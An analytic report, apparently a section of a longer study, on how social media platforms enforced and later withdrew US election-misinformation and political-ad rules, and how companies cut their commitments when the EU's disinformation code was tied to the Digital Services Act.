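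Facebook's US results look much better when its misses are measured against all ads instead of only the undeclared ones. US pages that were clearly political failed to declare 11,356 ads, and Facebook caught 416 of them, or 3.7%. But the 10,940 it missed were less than 1% of all the ads those pages ran, because the advertisers had declared nearly all the rest. In Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia, between 30% and 45% of ads from such pages were neither declared nor flagged. The disclosure rule worked in the US mainly because advertisers obeyed it, since Facebook caught few of the ads that broke it.

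Facebook's temporary ban on political ads after the 2020 vote was a harder test, since obeying it meant running no political ads at all. The researchers found 1,018 pages that had run only declared political ads before the election and then ran 71,426 undeclared ads after it, which the researchers considered very likely political. A US senator who had spent almost $10 million on ads also ran undeclared ads after the vote.

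Facebook could have caught many of the missed ads with simple checks. Its software seemed to ignore the category a page had chosen for itself, such as "Politician". The team recommended stricter monitoring of pages in political categories and penalties for repeat offenders, such as temporary advertising bans.

### Test ads with false voting information

In October 2022 Global Witness, a campaign group, and Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research team at New York University, submitted the same 20 ads to Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, half in English and half in Spanish. In each language, five ads gave false information, such as a wrong election date, and five attacked the legitimacy of the electoral process. The researchers aimed the ads at five states with close races, used dummy accounts and did not declare the ads as political. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* (2022) reports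 that they deleted the ads once each platform had responded, so no voter saw them.

TikTok rejected only two ads, both claiming that voters had to be vaccinated against COVID-19. YouTube rejected half within a day and the rest within a few days, and banned the channel that carried them. The researchers tested Facebook twice, first from the UK and two days later from a different account in the US, and found no consistent pattern in its decisions. Both times, it approved a Spanish-language ad telling people to vote twice.

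Global Witness repeated the exercise with eight ads shortly before the 2024 presidential election.

| Test | Ads | TikTok approved | Facebook approved | YouTube approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 midterms | 20 | 18 | 5, then 7 | 0 |
| 2024 presidential election | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The ad that Facebook approved in 2024 claimed that only people with a valid driver's licence could vote. YouTube rejected four of the eight ads outright and paused the account until the researchers provided more verification (Oremus, 2024). The Associated Press reported that Global Witness saw improvement since 2022, especially at Facebook (Newsday, 2024).

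Meta objected both times that the samples were small, and the objection was fair. A platform that rejects all 20 test ads could still be approving up to 14% of such ads, at the 95% confidence level. With eight ads, the limit rises to 31%. The evidence that Facebook improved is weak for the same reason. At its 2022 approval rate of 12 in 40, Facebook would have had about a one in four chance of approving no more than one of eight ads.

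TikTok said in 2024 that it had wrongly approved four ads at the first stage of moderation and that none of them had run (Fortune, 2024). The method can't show whether later checks would have stopped the ads, because the researchers withdraw them first. However, NBC News found 52 ads with political themes running on TikTok in September 2024, apparently in breach of the ban.

The test does reveal differences between countries. In 2022, YouTube rejected every ad in the US but approved every ad in a similar test in Brazil. Facebook also approved every ad in an earlier Brazilian test. Before the 2024 UK general election, TikTok and YouTube both rejected a set of prohibited ads, which Global Witness (2024) contrasted with their failures elsewhere. YouTube's success in the US suggests that its failure in Brazil was due more to a lack of effort than to technical limits.

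Ad tests miss paid promotion that bypasses the ad system. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026), published in October just before the midterms, reported that 35% of the TikTok influencers approached in a sting agreed to promote candidates without disclosing the payment. The sting tested the influencers rather than TikTok, but TikTok's ad reviewers never see private payments of this kind.

### Wrongful removals and appeals

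Enforcement also fails when a company acts against people who have broken no rule. In the sample that Le Pochat and colleagues judged, 24% of the flagged ads were for commercial products and services. Facebook wrongly labelled a Las Vegas Ford dealer's ad for new cars as political, for example (Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook*). An earlier study of 2018 and 2019, by some of the same researchers, put the share of false detections at 79%, so Facebook's precision may have improved.

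On appeal, Facebook reversed only 1,413 of its takedowns, a little over 1% of all the ads it flagged during the study, although the sample suggests that more than half were wrong.

In the European Union, by contrast, TikTok users won 83.1% of their appeals against video removals under the platform's civic and election integrity rules in the first half of 2025, according to *The Great Retreat*, a review by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN). The network asked whether TikTok was too harsh at first or whether its decisions could not withstand a challenge. It suggested that TikTok should more often add context instead of removing videos. The network's members are fact-checkers, who would supply much of that context.

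The 83.1% covers only the removals that users appealed, so it is not TikTok's overall error rate. People who believe they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. If users appealed one removal in ten, the successful appeals would amount to about 8% of all removals. The figure does show that TikTok usually reversed disputed removals when it reviewed them.

A company may remove some videos wrongly and miss others that break the same policy. Platforms often cite the number of videos they removed as proof of enforcement, but that count doesn't measure either error.

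### Community Notes

Community Notes are X's main remedy under its voting rule, and Meta launched its own version in the US in 2025. A note becomes visible only when users who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. This requirement is meant to keep out partisan notes, but it also blocks most of the others. Fewer than 10% of proposed notes on X become visible, according to EFCSN, and those that do often appear too late to matter. Notes are even less likely to appear on posts about polarised subjects.

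During the 2024 European Parliament election, fact-checkers in EFCSN also found that fewer than 15% of the X posts they had identified as disinformation carried a visible note.

Meta reported 900 visible notes in the first six months of its US programme. Over a similar period it put fact-checking labels on about 35 million Facebook posts in the EU. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because one fact-check can lead to labels on many posts, but that alone cannot explain such a wide gap.

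X told ISD in 2024 that Community Notes had grown from 100,000 to 600,000 contributors since October 2023, which Frances-Wright and colleagues considered a positive sign. EFCSN has since reported falling participation, as contributors see few of their notes appear, and says X has turned to AI to write some notes.

### Staff cuts

Software does most of the detecting, but people write the rules and judge the hard cases. Platforms disclose little about how many people do this work, and Silva and Schwanke had trouble finding public data on it.

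X made the deepest cuts. The company shed an estimated 80% of its staff after Musk bought it. In September 2023 news reports said it had halved its election integrity team, and Musk posted in response that the team was "gone". Frances-Wright and colleagues also found that the team was cut by half, while Accountable Tech (2024) described it as completely dismantled. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, acknowledged at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing that the company needed more moderators.

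Meta publicized its dedicated election team before the 2022 midterms and reportedly cut it afterwards, even though it was adding a new network, Threads. In 2024 Meta said that around 40,000 people worldwide worked on safety and security and that it had spent more than $20 billion on this since 2016. Neither figure shows how many people worked on elections. Meta also ran election operations centres with staff from several departments, but did not say how much time those staff spent on elections.

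Frances-Wright and colleagues reported no cuts to the election teams at YouTube, Snap or TikTok. Yet TikTok did worst in both rounds of test ads, and Facebook did no worse in 2024 than in 2022, despite the reported cuts. Headcount is evidently a poor guide to how well a company screens ads. It may matter more for disputed claims in ordinary posts, which software is less able to judge, but no comparably good audit has tested that.

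### The loss of outside access

Several methods behind these findings have become harder to repeat. Le Pochat and colleagues found many of the political pages they studied through lists on Meta's CrowdTangle tool, and those lists alone led them to 14,263 missed ads. Meta closed CrowdTangle in the run-up to the 2024 election.

Fact-checking organisations that work with Meta get automatic access to the Meta Content Library, which replaced CrowdTangle and which the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) calls essential to their work. Other fact-checkers must apply through a separate process, which the network wants Meta to simplify. Since Meta has ended its US fact-checking programme, American fact-checkers presumably have to use this slower process.

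The audit also depended on copying data from the Ad Library's public website, which Facebook's terms may prohibit. The library's automated search interface returned only ads already marked as political, so researchers could not use it to find political ads that Facebook had missed. These missed ads disappeared from the library as soon as they stopped running.

Outsiders have lost more access to data at X. The company closed its archive of political ads, raised the price of its data, and in 2022 stopped publishing its twice-yearly transparency report, which had a section on election integrity. X told ISD in 2024 that it aimed to resume regular disclosures but gave no date. It does publish comprehensive data about Community Notes, which is why researchers know how rarely the notes appear.

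TikTok had no searchable ad library for the US in 2024, so outsiders could not estimate how many political ads were evading its ban. In May 2024 it added a monthly report on covert influence operations. Google already published counts of removed content and a quarterly bulletin on such operations. But when Accountable Tech examined ten platforms in February 2024, none gave outsiders open data on the election posts reaching the most people.

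Company reports can still expose a change if they include the same measure each time. In the EU, the number of Instagram posts and other items that Meta gave a fact-checking label fell from 2.2 million in one six-month report to 880,000 in the next. Meta offered no explanation, but EFCSN could see the drop and ask about it, which nobody could do with Twitter's rule in 2021.

Le Pochat and Edelson argue that their findings are a reason to make data access mandatory. A legal duty already makes a difference at X, which runs a searchable library of the ads it shows in the EU, where the law requires one. For ads aimed at the US, it offers data but no comparable library.

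Researchers can still submit test ads without the company's permission, but the results can't show how many real ads or posts get through.

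## Why platforms withdrew their rules

Twitter quietly stopped enforcing its rule on election results in March 2021, revived it for the 2022 midterms and narrowed it a year later. That sequence suggests that companies keep election rules while journalists and politicians are watching and let them lapse when attention moves elsewhere. If so, anyone can predict from the election calendar when a pledge will weaken.

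There are four other possible explanations. Politicians may have pressed the companies to drop rules that the politicians disliked, the companies may have wanted to save money, a new owner may have wanted different rules, or executives may have sincerely concluded that they were removing too much content.

Each possible cause would leave different evidence. If attention faded, platforms should have introduced rules before elections and let them lapse afterward without an announcement. Political pressure should lead platforms to reverse their rules when a new party or leader takes power, and a company that wants credit for a reversal will announce it. Cost cutting should coincide with layoffs and affect the rules that need the most staff. A new owner should change the rules at one company but not at its rivals. Executives who have changed their minds should give reasons, apply them to similar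 cases and stick to them when they become inconvenient.

### Rules added and withdrawn, quarter by quarter

Pitt Cyber's timeline allows a rough test. The table counts its entries for Meta, Twitter, Google and TikTok. An entry is an addition if the company introduced or tightened a rule, label or public tool on elections, political advertising or false information, and a withdrawal if it ended or loosened one. Temporary measures count here, unlike in the list of fourteen rules. Staffing, testimony, reports, decisions about particular accounts or posts, and revisions that didn't clearly tighten or loosen a measure don't count. Two entries about the same change count once. Another reader's counts would differ by one or two in some cells.

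Each cell gives additions, then withdrawals. Federal general elections fall in the last quarter of even years.

| Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 2017 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| 2018 | 1 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| 2019 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 8 / 0 |
| 2020 | 5 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 15 / 0 | 11 / 0 |
| 2021 | 4 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
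| 2022 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| 2023 | 3 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 5 / 0 |
| 2024 | 4 / 1 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 2 | 3 / 0 |
| 2025 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

The additions follow the election calendar closely. Of the 109 additions, 32 came between July and September of an election year, compared with three in the same months of odd-numbered years. Excluding 2020, the figures are 17 and three. The companies also added more rules before presidential elections, which draw more attention, than before midterms. They made 35 additions in the twelve months to September 2020 and 17 in the twelve months to September 2024, compared with 12 before the 2018 midterms and 8 before the 2022 midterms.

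Bad press seems to prompt action on other subjects too. *Reddit and the Fourth Estate* (2021) found that pressure from the media and from inside the site fully accounted for the link between a community's toxicity and Reddit's intervention against it. However, this finding offers little evidence about when a company stops acting.

The 14 withdrawals follow the calendar less closely. Nine came in odd years, and at least that many would do so by chance about one time in five. The timeline mostly records changes that somebody announced or reported, which biases the count against the attention explanation. Twitter's lapse, for example, is listed under January 2022, when the company disclosed it. Listing it under March 2021, when it began, would put ten of the 14 in odd years, and chance would produce at least ten about one time in eleven.

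No withdrawal appears before 2021. The companies had made 21 additions by the end of 2018, and they withdrew nothing in 2019, a year with no federal general election. The Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, over a political consultancy's misuse of Facebook users' data, may have kept journalists interested. But a year without an election was evidently not enough on its own to make the companies withdraw rules.

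The run-up to the 2026 midterms was quieter than earlier ones. The January 2026 version of Pitt Cyber's timeline lists no new US election rules for that vote, although in 2022 the first additions came only in July. In June 2026, Just Security's *What Online Platforms Can and Must Do* described platforms as unlikely to prepare on the scale of 2020 or 2024. If attention alone led platforms to adopt rules, another national election should have brought another burst of them.

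### When power changed hands

It is hard to tell from dates alone whether platforms withdrew rules because attention faded or because political pressure changed, since power in Washington usually changes hands just after an election, when attention fades. The direction of the political change helps distinguish the two. The 2018 and 2020 elections moved power towards Democrats, who mostly wanted stricter rules, while those of 2022 and 2024 moved it towards Republicans, many of whom regarded the rules as censorship. Fading attention should have led companies to drop rules after all four elections, but they made two withdrawals in 2019 and 2021 combined, one of them the end of a temporary ad freeze, and seven in 2023 and 2025.

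That comparison favours political pressure as the explanation, but not decisively. The companies had more rules to drop by 2023, and Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and a wave of layoffs came within months of the Republican takeover of the House.

Once they controlled the House, Republicans investigated whether the Biden administration had forced platforms to remove lawful posts. The House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee issued dozens of subpoenas and obtained tens of thousands of documents. They cited an email from the administration's third day in which the White House demanded that Twitter remove a tweet by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) reports the interim finding that Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their policies by the end of 2021 in direct response to White House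 criticism.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, partly supported the committee in an August 2024 letter to its chairman, Jim Jordan. He wrote that senior officials had "repeatedly pressured" Facebook over COVID-19 posts, according to DW's *Zuckerberg* (2024). But he also wrote that "it was our decision" what to remove, as Fox Business' *Meta CEO admits Biden-Harris admin pressured company to censor Americans* reported. Pressure from the Biden White House can't have led to the election rules in any case, since the rules about who won date from 2020, when Donald Trump was president.

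The same dispute reached the Supreme Court in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Missouri and Louisiana sued in May 2022, alleging that federal officials had pushed platforms into suppressing conservative speech, including speech about elections. In July 2023 a district judge barred much of the government from contacting platforms about content. An appeals court threw out nine of the order's ten provisions two months later.

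In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not linked the moderation they complained of to the officials they were suing, so the Court did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. Justice Barrett wrote that platforms had "independent incentives to moderate content" (DiResta 2025, *Speech, Coercion, and the Myth of the Censorship Regime*).

DiResta is not neutral, because she worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, whose researchers the committee investigated and a conservative legal group sued. But her account of the committee's evidence is specific. Two witnesses had alleged that a government-directed network of academics censored 22 million tweets. The documents showed that teams of mostly student researchers had flagged about 4,700 links. The companies ignored 65% of these and labelled most of the rest.

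The lawsuit explains little of the retreat. YouTube dropped its rule a month before the district judge's order, and Meta ended fact-checking six months after the government had won. Although the judge saw a vast censorship campaign, the order exempted contacts about voter suppression, the one subject on which all four platforms kept their rules. The platforms dropped their rules on disputed claims, which were the subject of the political fight.

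### Meta's reversal in January 2025

Meta is the clearest example of a platform withdrawing rules under pressure. On 7 January 2025, thirteen days before Trump's inauguration, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its US fact-checking programme and replace it with user-written notes. Meta also loosened its rules on speech about immigrants, women and transgender people, reserved its automatic filters for the most serious violations, and brought political posts back into users' feeds.

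Zuckerberg presented Meta's rule changes as a return to the principle of free expression. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025), he recalled a speech on the subject he had given at Georgetown five years earlier, and said that governments and traditional media had pushed for ever more censorship. He also said that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created, especially in the US.

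Other events of the preceding months suggest a different explanation. In a book published before the 2024 election, Trump accused Zuckerberg of plotting against him in 2020 and warned that if Zuckerberg did anything illegal again "he will spend the rest of his life in prison". Zuckerberg and his wife had donated $419.5 million to help run the 2020 election. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* (2025) recounts the threat and adds that Brendan Carr, Trump's choice to lead the Federal Communications Commission, had recently attacked Meta's fact-checking. The government was also pursuing an antitrust case against Meta.

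When reporters asked Trump whether his threats had caused Meta's policy change, he answered "probably". A politician has every reason to claim such a victory, so the remark proves little. Meta's conduct is better evidence. Its executives reportedly told Trump's officials about the change in advance, while the fact-checkers learned of it that morning. Its new policy chief, the Republican Joel Kaplan, explained it on *Fox & Friends*. Later that month Meta agreed to pay Trump $25 million over the suspension of his accounts.

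Sincere belief may still have played a part. Zuckerberg had already defended running political ads in October 2019, when Twitter was about to ban them. But he held the same views throughout 2020, while his company was adding restrictions almost monthly, so his views can't explain why the policy changed when it did. In his August 2024 letter, he had written that Meta should not compromise its standards under pressure from "any Administration in either direction", The Hill's *Zuckerberg says Biden officials ‘pressured’ Meta to ‘censor’ content* reported. Five months later he changed those standards in a way that satisfied the incoming administration.

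### YouTube's two explanations

When YouTube dropped its rule on past elections in June 2023, it argued that removing videos that broke the rule curbed some misinformation but might also curtail political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence or other real-world harm". YouTube published no evidence for this claim. When asked how the company had reached its finding, a spokesperson referred reporters back to the same statement, according to Axios' *YouTube reverses misinformation policy to allow U.S. election denialism* (2023).

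If YouTube had been acting on that principle, it would presumably have applied it elsewhere, but it kept the rule for German and Brazilian elections. YouTube could argue that the risk of violence differed between countries, but it never did so publicly.

The second explanation came in September 2025, when YouTube offered banned creators a way to return. In a letter answering subpoenas from Jordan's committee, lawyers for its parent company, Alphabet, attributed the decision to a commitment to free speech "no matter the political atmosphere", according to AP's *YouTube to start bringing back creators banned for misinformation*. The lawyers wrote that Biden officials had pressed the company over videos that broke no rule, but that YouTube had continued to enforce its policies independently.

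Jamie Raskin (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, contrasted that unsworn letter with the committee's own interviews. Twenty Alphabet employees, who could be prosecuted for false statements, had testified, and none had described coercion by the Biden administration. Within days of the letter, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspended account. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed to other events that month. On 2 September a judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and two days later Trump hosted Google executives at the White House.

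Raskin and Warren are opponents of the president, and neither produced evidence of a bargain. Still, the sequence of events makes it hard to believe that the company acted without regard to politics. The concessions did not end the pressure, and sixteen Republican attorneys general later wrote to Alphabet alleging that YouTube was still suppressing conservatives, according to State AG Report's *Republican AGs Press Alphabet on YouTube Moderation Practices*.

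### A new owner and smaller budgets

Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 best explains why the platform withdrew its rules. The company loosened several election rules within eleven months of the purchase. It also dropped its COVID-19 misinformation rule in November 2022 without an announcement, according to Popular Science's *Twitter quietly removed its ban on COVID-19 misinformation last week*. X described the return of political ads as part of its commitment to free expression. Musk said he cut the election integrity team because it had been undermining election integrity.

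A change of ownership doesn't explain why platforms in general withdrew their rules. Twitter had closed its political ad archive and stopped enforcing its rule on the 2020 result before Musk bought it. After the purchase, Meta made seven of the withdrawals in the count and Twitter made three. Zuckerberg controlled Meta throughout. Musk may have made it easier for his rivals to withdraw rules by drawing most of the criticism, but no company has given that as a reason.

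The withdrawals of 2022 and 2023 coincided with cost cutting, which may help explain them. VOA's *Social Media Platforms Cut Back on Disinformation Restraints* (2023) reported that platforms loosened their rules amid layoffs, cost savings and pressure from the right. In the month that YouTube dropped its rule, a Senate committee letter described layoffs that had left the company with only one person leading misinformation policy worldwide. Cost cutting would also explain why all the rules that required people to judge contested claims ended, while rules that were cheaper to enforce survived.

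Those were also the rules that Republicans most disliked, so the pattern fits both explanations. Meta's changes of January 2025 help to separate them. Ending payments to fact-checkers saved money, and Meta had been reducing that spending for a couple of years. Allowing more insults about gender saved very little, and moving moderation teams from California to Texas to counter a perception of liberal bias was a political gesture. Smaller budgets probably made it easier for platforms to drop rules without determining which rules they dropped.

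### The free-expression case

The case for withdrawing the rules should be judged separately from the companies' motives. A few companies decide what billions of people can say to each other on their platforms, and a rule against false claims about an election makes a private company the judge of a political dispute. Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union argued in 2023 that companies in that position should "err on the side of allowing a wide range of political speech", CJR reported. Another argument, roughly the one Twitter made, is that false claims about the count can no longer stop the transfer of power once the winner has taken office.

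Officials can also exploit such rules. A company that removes false posts will receive government requests about which posts are false, such as the email about Kennedy's tweet. Even requests that are not legally coercive can affect what people can read.

Another reason was mistaken enforcement, as seen in the Facebook ad audit and TikTok's appeals in the EU. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the share of correct removals above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was still wrong after a year of reform. Meta estimated the errors at under 0.1% of everything people posted, which could mean as many as 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts and comments.

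The errors affect people of all political views. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, pointed to reports that Meta's systems had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content, and supported moves towards freer expression whatever the political motive behind them. Meta has also drawn sustained criticism from the left for removing posts in support of Palestinians. Some experts said in VOA's *Experts Divided as YouTube Reverses Policy on Election Misinformation* that YouTube had removed legitimate videos under its rule.

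The benefit of removal may also be small. Several researchers think false news had less influence on the 2016 election, and on politics generally, than people assume. CJR also cites a study of YouTube in which users who already doubted the 2020 result were shown three times as many election-denial videos as other users. If most viewers already believe these claims, removing the videos will change few votes.

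Defenders of the withdrawals think there are better tools than removing false claims. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who founded FactCheck.org, prefers checking such claims to blocking them. FIRE, a free speech group, noted that Meta's changes closely followed recommendations FIRE had made in 2024. Inserra (2025), in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, praised the changes in the name of a culture of freer expression, but accepted that a private company may moderate as it sees fit.

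### The reply

These arguments are strongest against YouTube's rule, which deleted videos, and much weaker against Meta's fact-checking programme, which labelled posts instead of deleting them. Even EFF counts fact-checking among the alternatives to censorship.

Community Notes, Meta's replacement for professional fact-checking, also depends on fact-checkers. Many notes on X cite the organisations that Meta stopped paying. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) treats the two methods as complementary and warns that cutting fact-checkers' funding will damage the quality of notes.

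Alexios Mantzarlis, who helped Meta set up its fact-checking partnerships, rejected the charge of bias. He argued that an even-handed checker will flag one side more often if that side shares more false stories. He also thought that much of what fact-checkers flagged was spam with no political content. His first point depends on who decides what is false, which is in dispute, but Zuckerberg offered no figures on bias to counter it.

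Meta reported that its US enforcement mistakes fell by roughly 50% between the end of 2024 and the start of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the total reduction at more than 75%. Meta later reported that 90% of Facebook removals were correct, but it had not published this figure before, so nobody outside the company can tell whether accuracy improved.

A company that removes less will make fewer mistakes even if it is no more accurate. Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in the same months, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. At the same error rate, wrongful spam removals would also have halved. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, made the same objection. Meta replied, in effect, that violating content had remained rare in most categories. None of these figures measures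 election claims or the accuracy of fact-checks, so they can't justify ending election rules or fact-checking.

Critics also dispute that votes are the right measure of harm. False claims of fraud may lead some people to threaten officials even without changing how anyone votes. After Meta reinstated Trump in January 2023, one critic cited Solomon Peña, a defeated Republican candidate whom police had arrested over shootings in New Mexico. Neither a single case nor YouTube's statement can show whether platform rules would have prevented violence. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, a review of misinformation regulation published in November 2026, concludes that the effects of Meta's switch to notes "remain to be established".

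### How far the attention explanation survives

The table sets the six rules that ended against the five explanations.

| Withdrawal | Best fit | Also plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, claims about the 2020 result | Fading attention | Change of mind |
| Meta, ads calling an election stolen | Unclear | Attention, pressure, cost |
| Twitter, ban on political ads | New owner | Need for revenue |
| YouTube, claims about past elections | Unclear | Pressure, cost, change of mind |
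| X, button for reporting election misinformation | New owner | Cost, attention |
| Meta, US fact-checking | Political pressure | Change of mind, cost |

Fading attention is the best explanation for only one of the six endings. It may have contributed to two more, including Meta's unannounced change to its ad rules in November 2022. Attention explains when companies write rules much better than it explains when they drop them.

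Attention also seems to affect when companies withdraw rules they want to drop for other reasons. Musk, Zuckerberg and YouTube's executives each had such reasons, and each avoided withdrawing rules in the last months before a federal general election, when doing so would have caused the most trouble.

The simple form of this explanation is wrong about 2023 and 2025, though. Attention to platform rules was intense in both years, but more of it came from opponents of the rules, who had gained subpoena power by 2023 and the presidency by 2025. They also scrutinized the people who had been monitoring the platforms. DiResta writes that the lawsuits and inquiries chilled her group's speech when it mattered most. The companies kept contested rules while the politicians able to hurt them supported those rules, and most dropped them when that changed.

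## What happened when voluntary rules were tied to law

In the United States, politicians could threaten platforms over their election rules, but no federal law required a company to have any. In 2025 the EU tied a voluntary code, which most of the same companies had signed, to a law that carries fines. Each company then had to decide which of its promises to let an auditor check.

### The code before 2025

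Platforms and advertising bodies first agreed on the Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018 to regulate themselves. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidance on the code's shortcomings in 2021. On 16 June 2022, 34 signatories presented a stronger version with 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures on subjects such as political advertising, fact-checking and data for researchers. Each signatory chose which to accept. Meta, Google, Twitter and Microsoft all signed, according to Reuters' *Meta, Google, Twitter vow to fight fake news better* (2022).

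Twitter left the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company and three months before the Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms. The platform, since renamed X, was still missing from the code's 42 signatories in February 2025, according to The Star's *Facebook, TikTok harden EU commitment to tackle disinformation* (2025).

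Platforms did a poor job of meeting even the voluntary code's reporting requirements. Nine academics examined the first reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter submitted under the 2022 version. They found missing or incomplete answers to 55% of the requests for descriptions and 64% of the requests for figures, according to The Journal, an Irish news site. They rated only the section on political advertising as adequate.

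### How the yardstick works

The DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to society. They must take reasonable steps, but the law leaves open what counts as reasonable. The code provides detailed measures that the Commission can compare with what a company does.

A company lists the measures it accepts in a public subscription document and gives reasons for those it leaves out. An independent auditor checks once a year whether the company kept to the list. If the auditor finds a fault, the company has a month to act on the recommendations and report back, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. The organisation is a nonprofit that supports democratic participation and has been a signatory since 2023.

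A company may still refuse a measure, or the whole code, but it must then show that it reduces the risk at least as well by other means. Refusing without a valid explanation can count against it. The Commission can fine a company it finds in breach of the DSA up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The fine is for failing to reduce the risk, so a broken promise under the code is evidence of a violation rather than a violation in itself.

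The European Union's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) still lets a company drop measures that are no longer "relevant, pertinent and practicable", or leave altogether by notifying the other signatories. The company also gives its auditors the benchmarks it used to judge its own compliance. The code applies only in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

The signatories asked for the new legal status in October 2024, and the code let them revise their choice of commitments before that status took effect. The Commission published the revised documents on 22 January 2025 and endorsed the new status on 13 February. Audits have covered the code since 1 July 2025.

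### What the companies dropped

Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) compared the 2022 documents with the revised ones. It counted a measure once for each service that had accepted it, so a measure that covered both Facebook and Instagram counts twice. The table adds up these counts across each company's services. The organisation's article gives slightly different figures for Bing, LinkedIn and Google Advertising, and the table uses the set that matches its overall total.

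| Company | Services counted | Measures, 2022 | Measures, 2025 | Change | Fact-checking measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, Bing Search, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 106 | −52% | 20, then 0 |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% | 11, then 8 |
| Google | YouTube, Google Search, Google Advertising | 226 | 155 | −31% | 20, then 0 |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | 292 | 253 | −13% | 22, then 18 |
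| Total | | 855 | 586 | −31% | 73, then 26 |

YouTube, Google Search, Bing Search and LinkedIn withdrew from every fact-checking commitment. Overall, the companies dropped 31% of their measures, but many of those they kept concern the running of the code, such as filing reports and attending meetings. Excluding those, the companies went from 490 measures to 273, a loss of 44%.

Some of the cuts matter less than they appear to. Google Advertising and TikTok each dropped all 24 of their measures on political advertising, saying they did not allow such ads in the EU. Democracy Reporting International replied that a company with a ban still has to decide which ads are political, and should report how many it removes. All the companies also dropped a commitment to fund an independent body to vet researchers who wanted data, but the DSA's own rules on data access for researchers had partly replaced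 it.

Google and LinkedIn gave weak reasons for dropping the fact-checking measures. Google wrote that the measures were not relevant, pertinent and practicable for YouTube and Search, which repeats the code's own test for dropping a measure. It said it had other tools for assessing accuracy but did not name them in the document. LinkedIn called the measures disproportionate to its risks, although its 2024 risk assessment had rated election misinformation as a high risk and listed outside fact-checkers among its remedies.

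Microsoft withdrew Bing Search from the commitments to work with other companies against manipulative practices such as malicious deepfakes, and to report on its policies against manipulation with AI-generated content. Less than a year earlier, Microsoft had signed the Munich accord, which covers largely the same issues.

### Did the law empty the code?

One reading of these figures is that companies withdraw voluntary commitments when these are tied to law, because they promise freely only while breaking a promise has no consequences. The timing fits this reading, since the companies had left most of these measures on their lists for 31 months and removed them when auditors were about to start checking.

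But companies also drop promises when no law is involved. An estimated 71% of the US platform rules examined earlier lasted longer than 30 months, and the EU signatories kept 69% of their measures over 31 months. The two lists are very different, so the closeness of the figures is partly luck. Still, there is no sign that the prospect of audits made companies abandon promises much faster than US platforms did without audits.

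Donald Trump may also have influenced how many measures the signatories dropped. The Commission published the revised documents two days after his inauguration, and Meta's referred to Mark Zuckerberg's announcement of 7 January about ending US fact-checking. The signatories had requested the change of status before Trump's election, so the legal process did not begin as a response to him.

The other reading is that the law exposed promises that companies had never meant to keep. *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), by the European fact-checkers' network EFCSN, says that some platforms were officially abandoning commitments they had ignored for years. According to EFCSN, YouTube promised in 2022 to consistently use fact-checkers' work, then for a time cited its activity in Indonesia as proof, with little or nothing to show in Europe.

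A survey offers a partial test. Botan (2026), in *Accountability in name only*, asked fact-checkers in 21 EU countries about their agreements with platforms. They reported 50:

| Service | Agreements reported | Fact-checking commitments in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 18 | Kept most |
| Instagram | 18 | Kept most |
| TikTok | 4 | Kept most, on a condition |
| Google Search | 4 | Left all |
| Bing | 4 | Left all |
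| YouTube | 2 | Left all |
| LinkedIn | 0 | Left all |

The services that left held ten of the 50 agreements together, so most had little to give up. As far as these fact-checkers could report, LinkedIn had not been doing the work it withdrew from.

Google Search, by contrast, dropped a feature that voters had been using, a special box for fact-checks in its results. Google reported showing these entries more than 120 million times in the EU in six months of 2024. In June 2025, a few months after leaving the commitments, it announced that it would remove the box because it was not commonly used. Google might have removed it without any change in the code. In the same year it stopped contributing to two funds for fact-checking and media literacy, to which it had committed about $13 million and €25 million.

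Staying in the code is also weak evidence that a company meant its promise. TikTok kept most of its fact-checking measures, yet the fact-checkers surveyed rated its cooperation "very poor", worse than Google's. Botan judged that no company fully complied with any of the three fact-checking commitments, and found that fact-checkers rarely learned whether their work had led to a label or reduced a post's reach.

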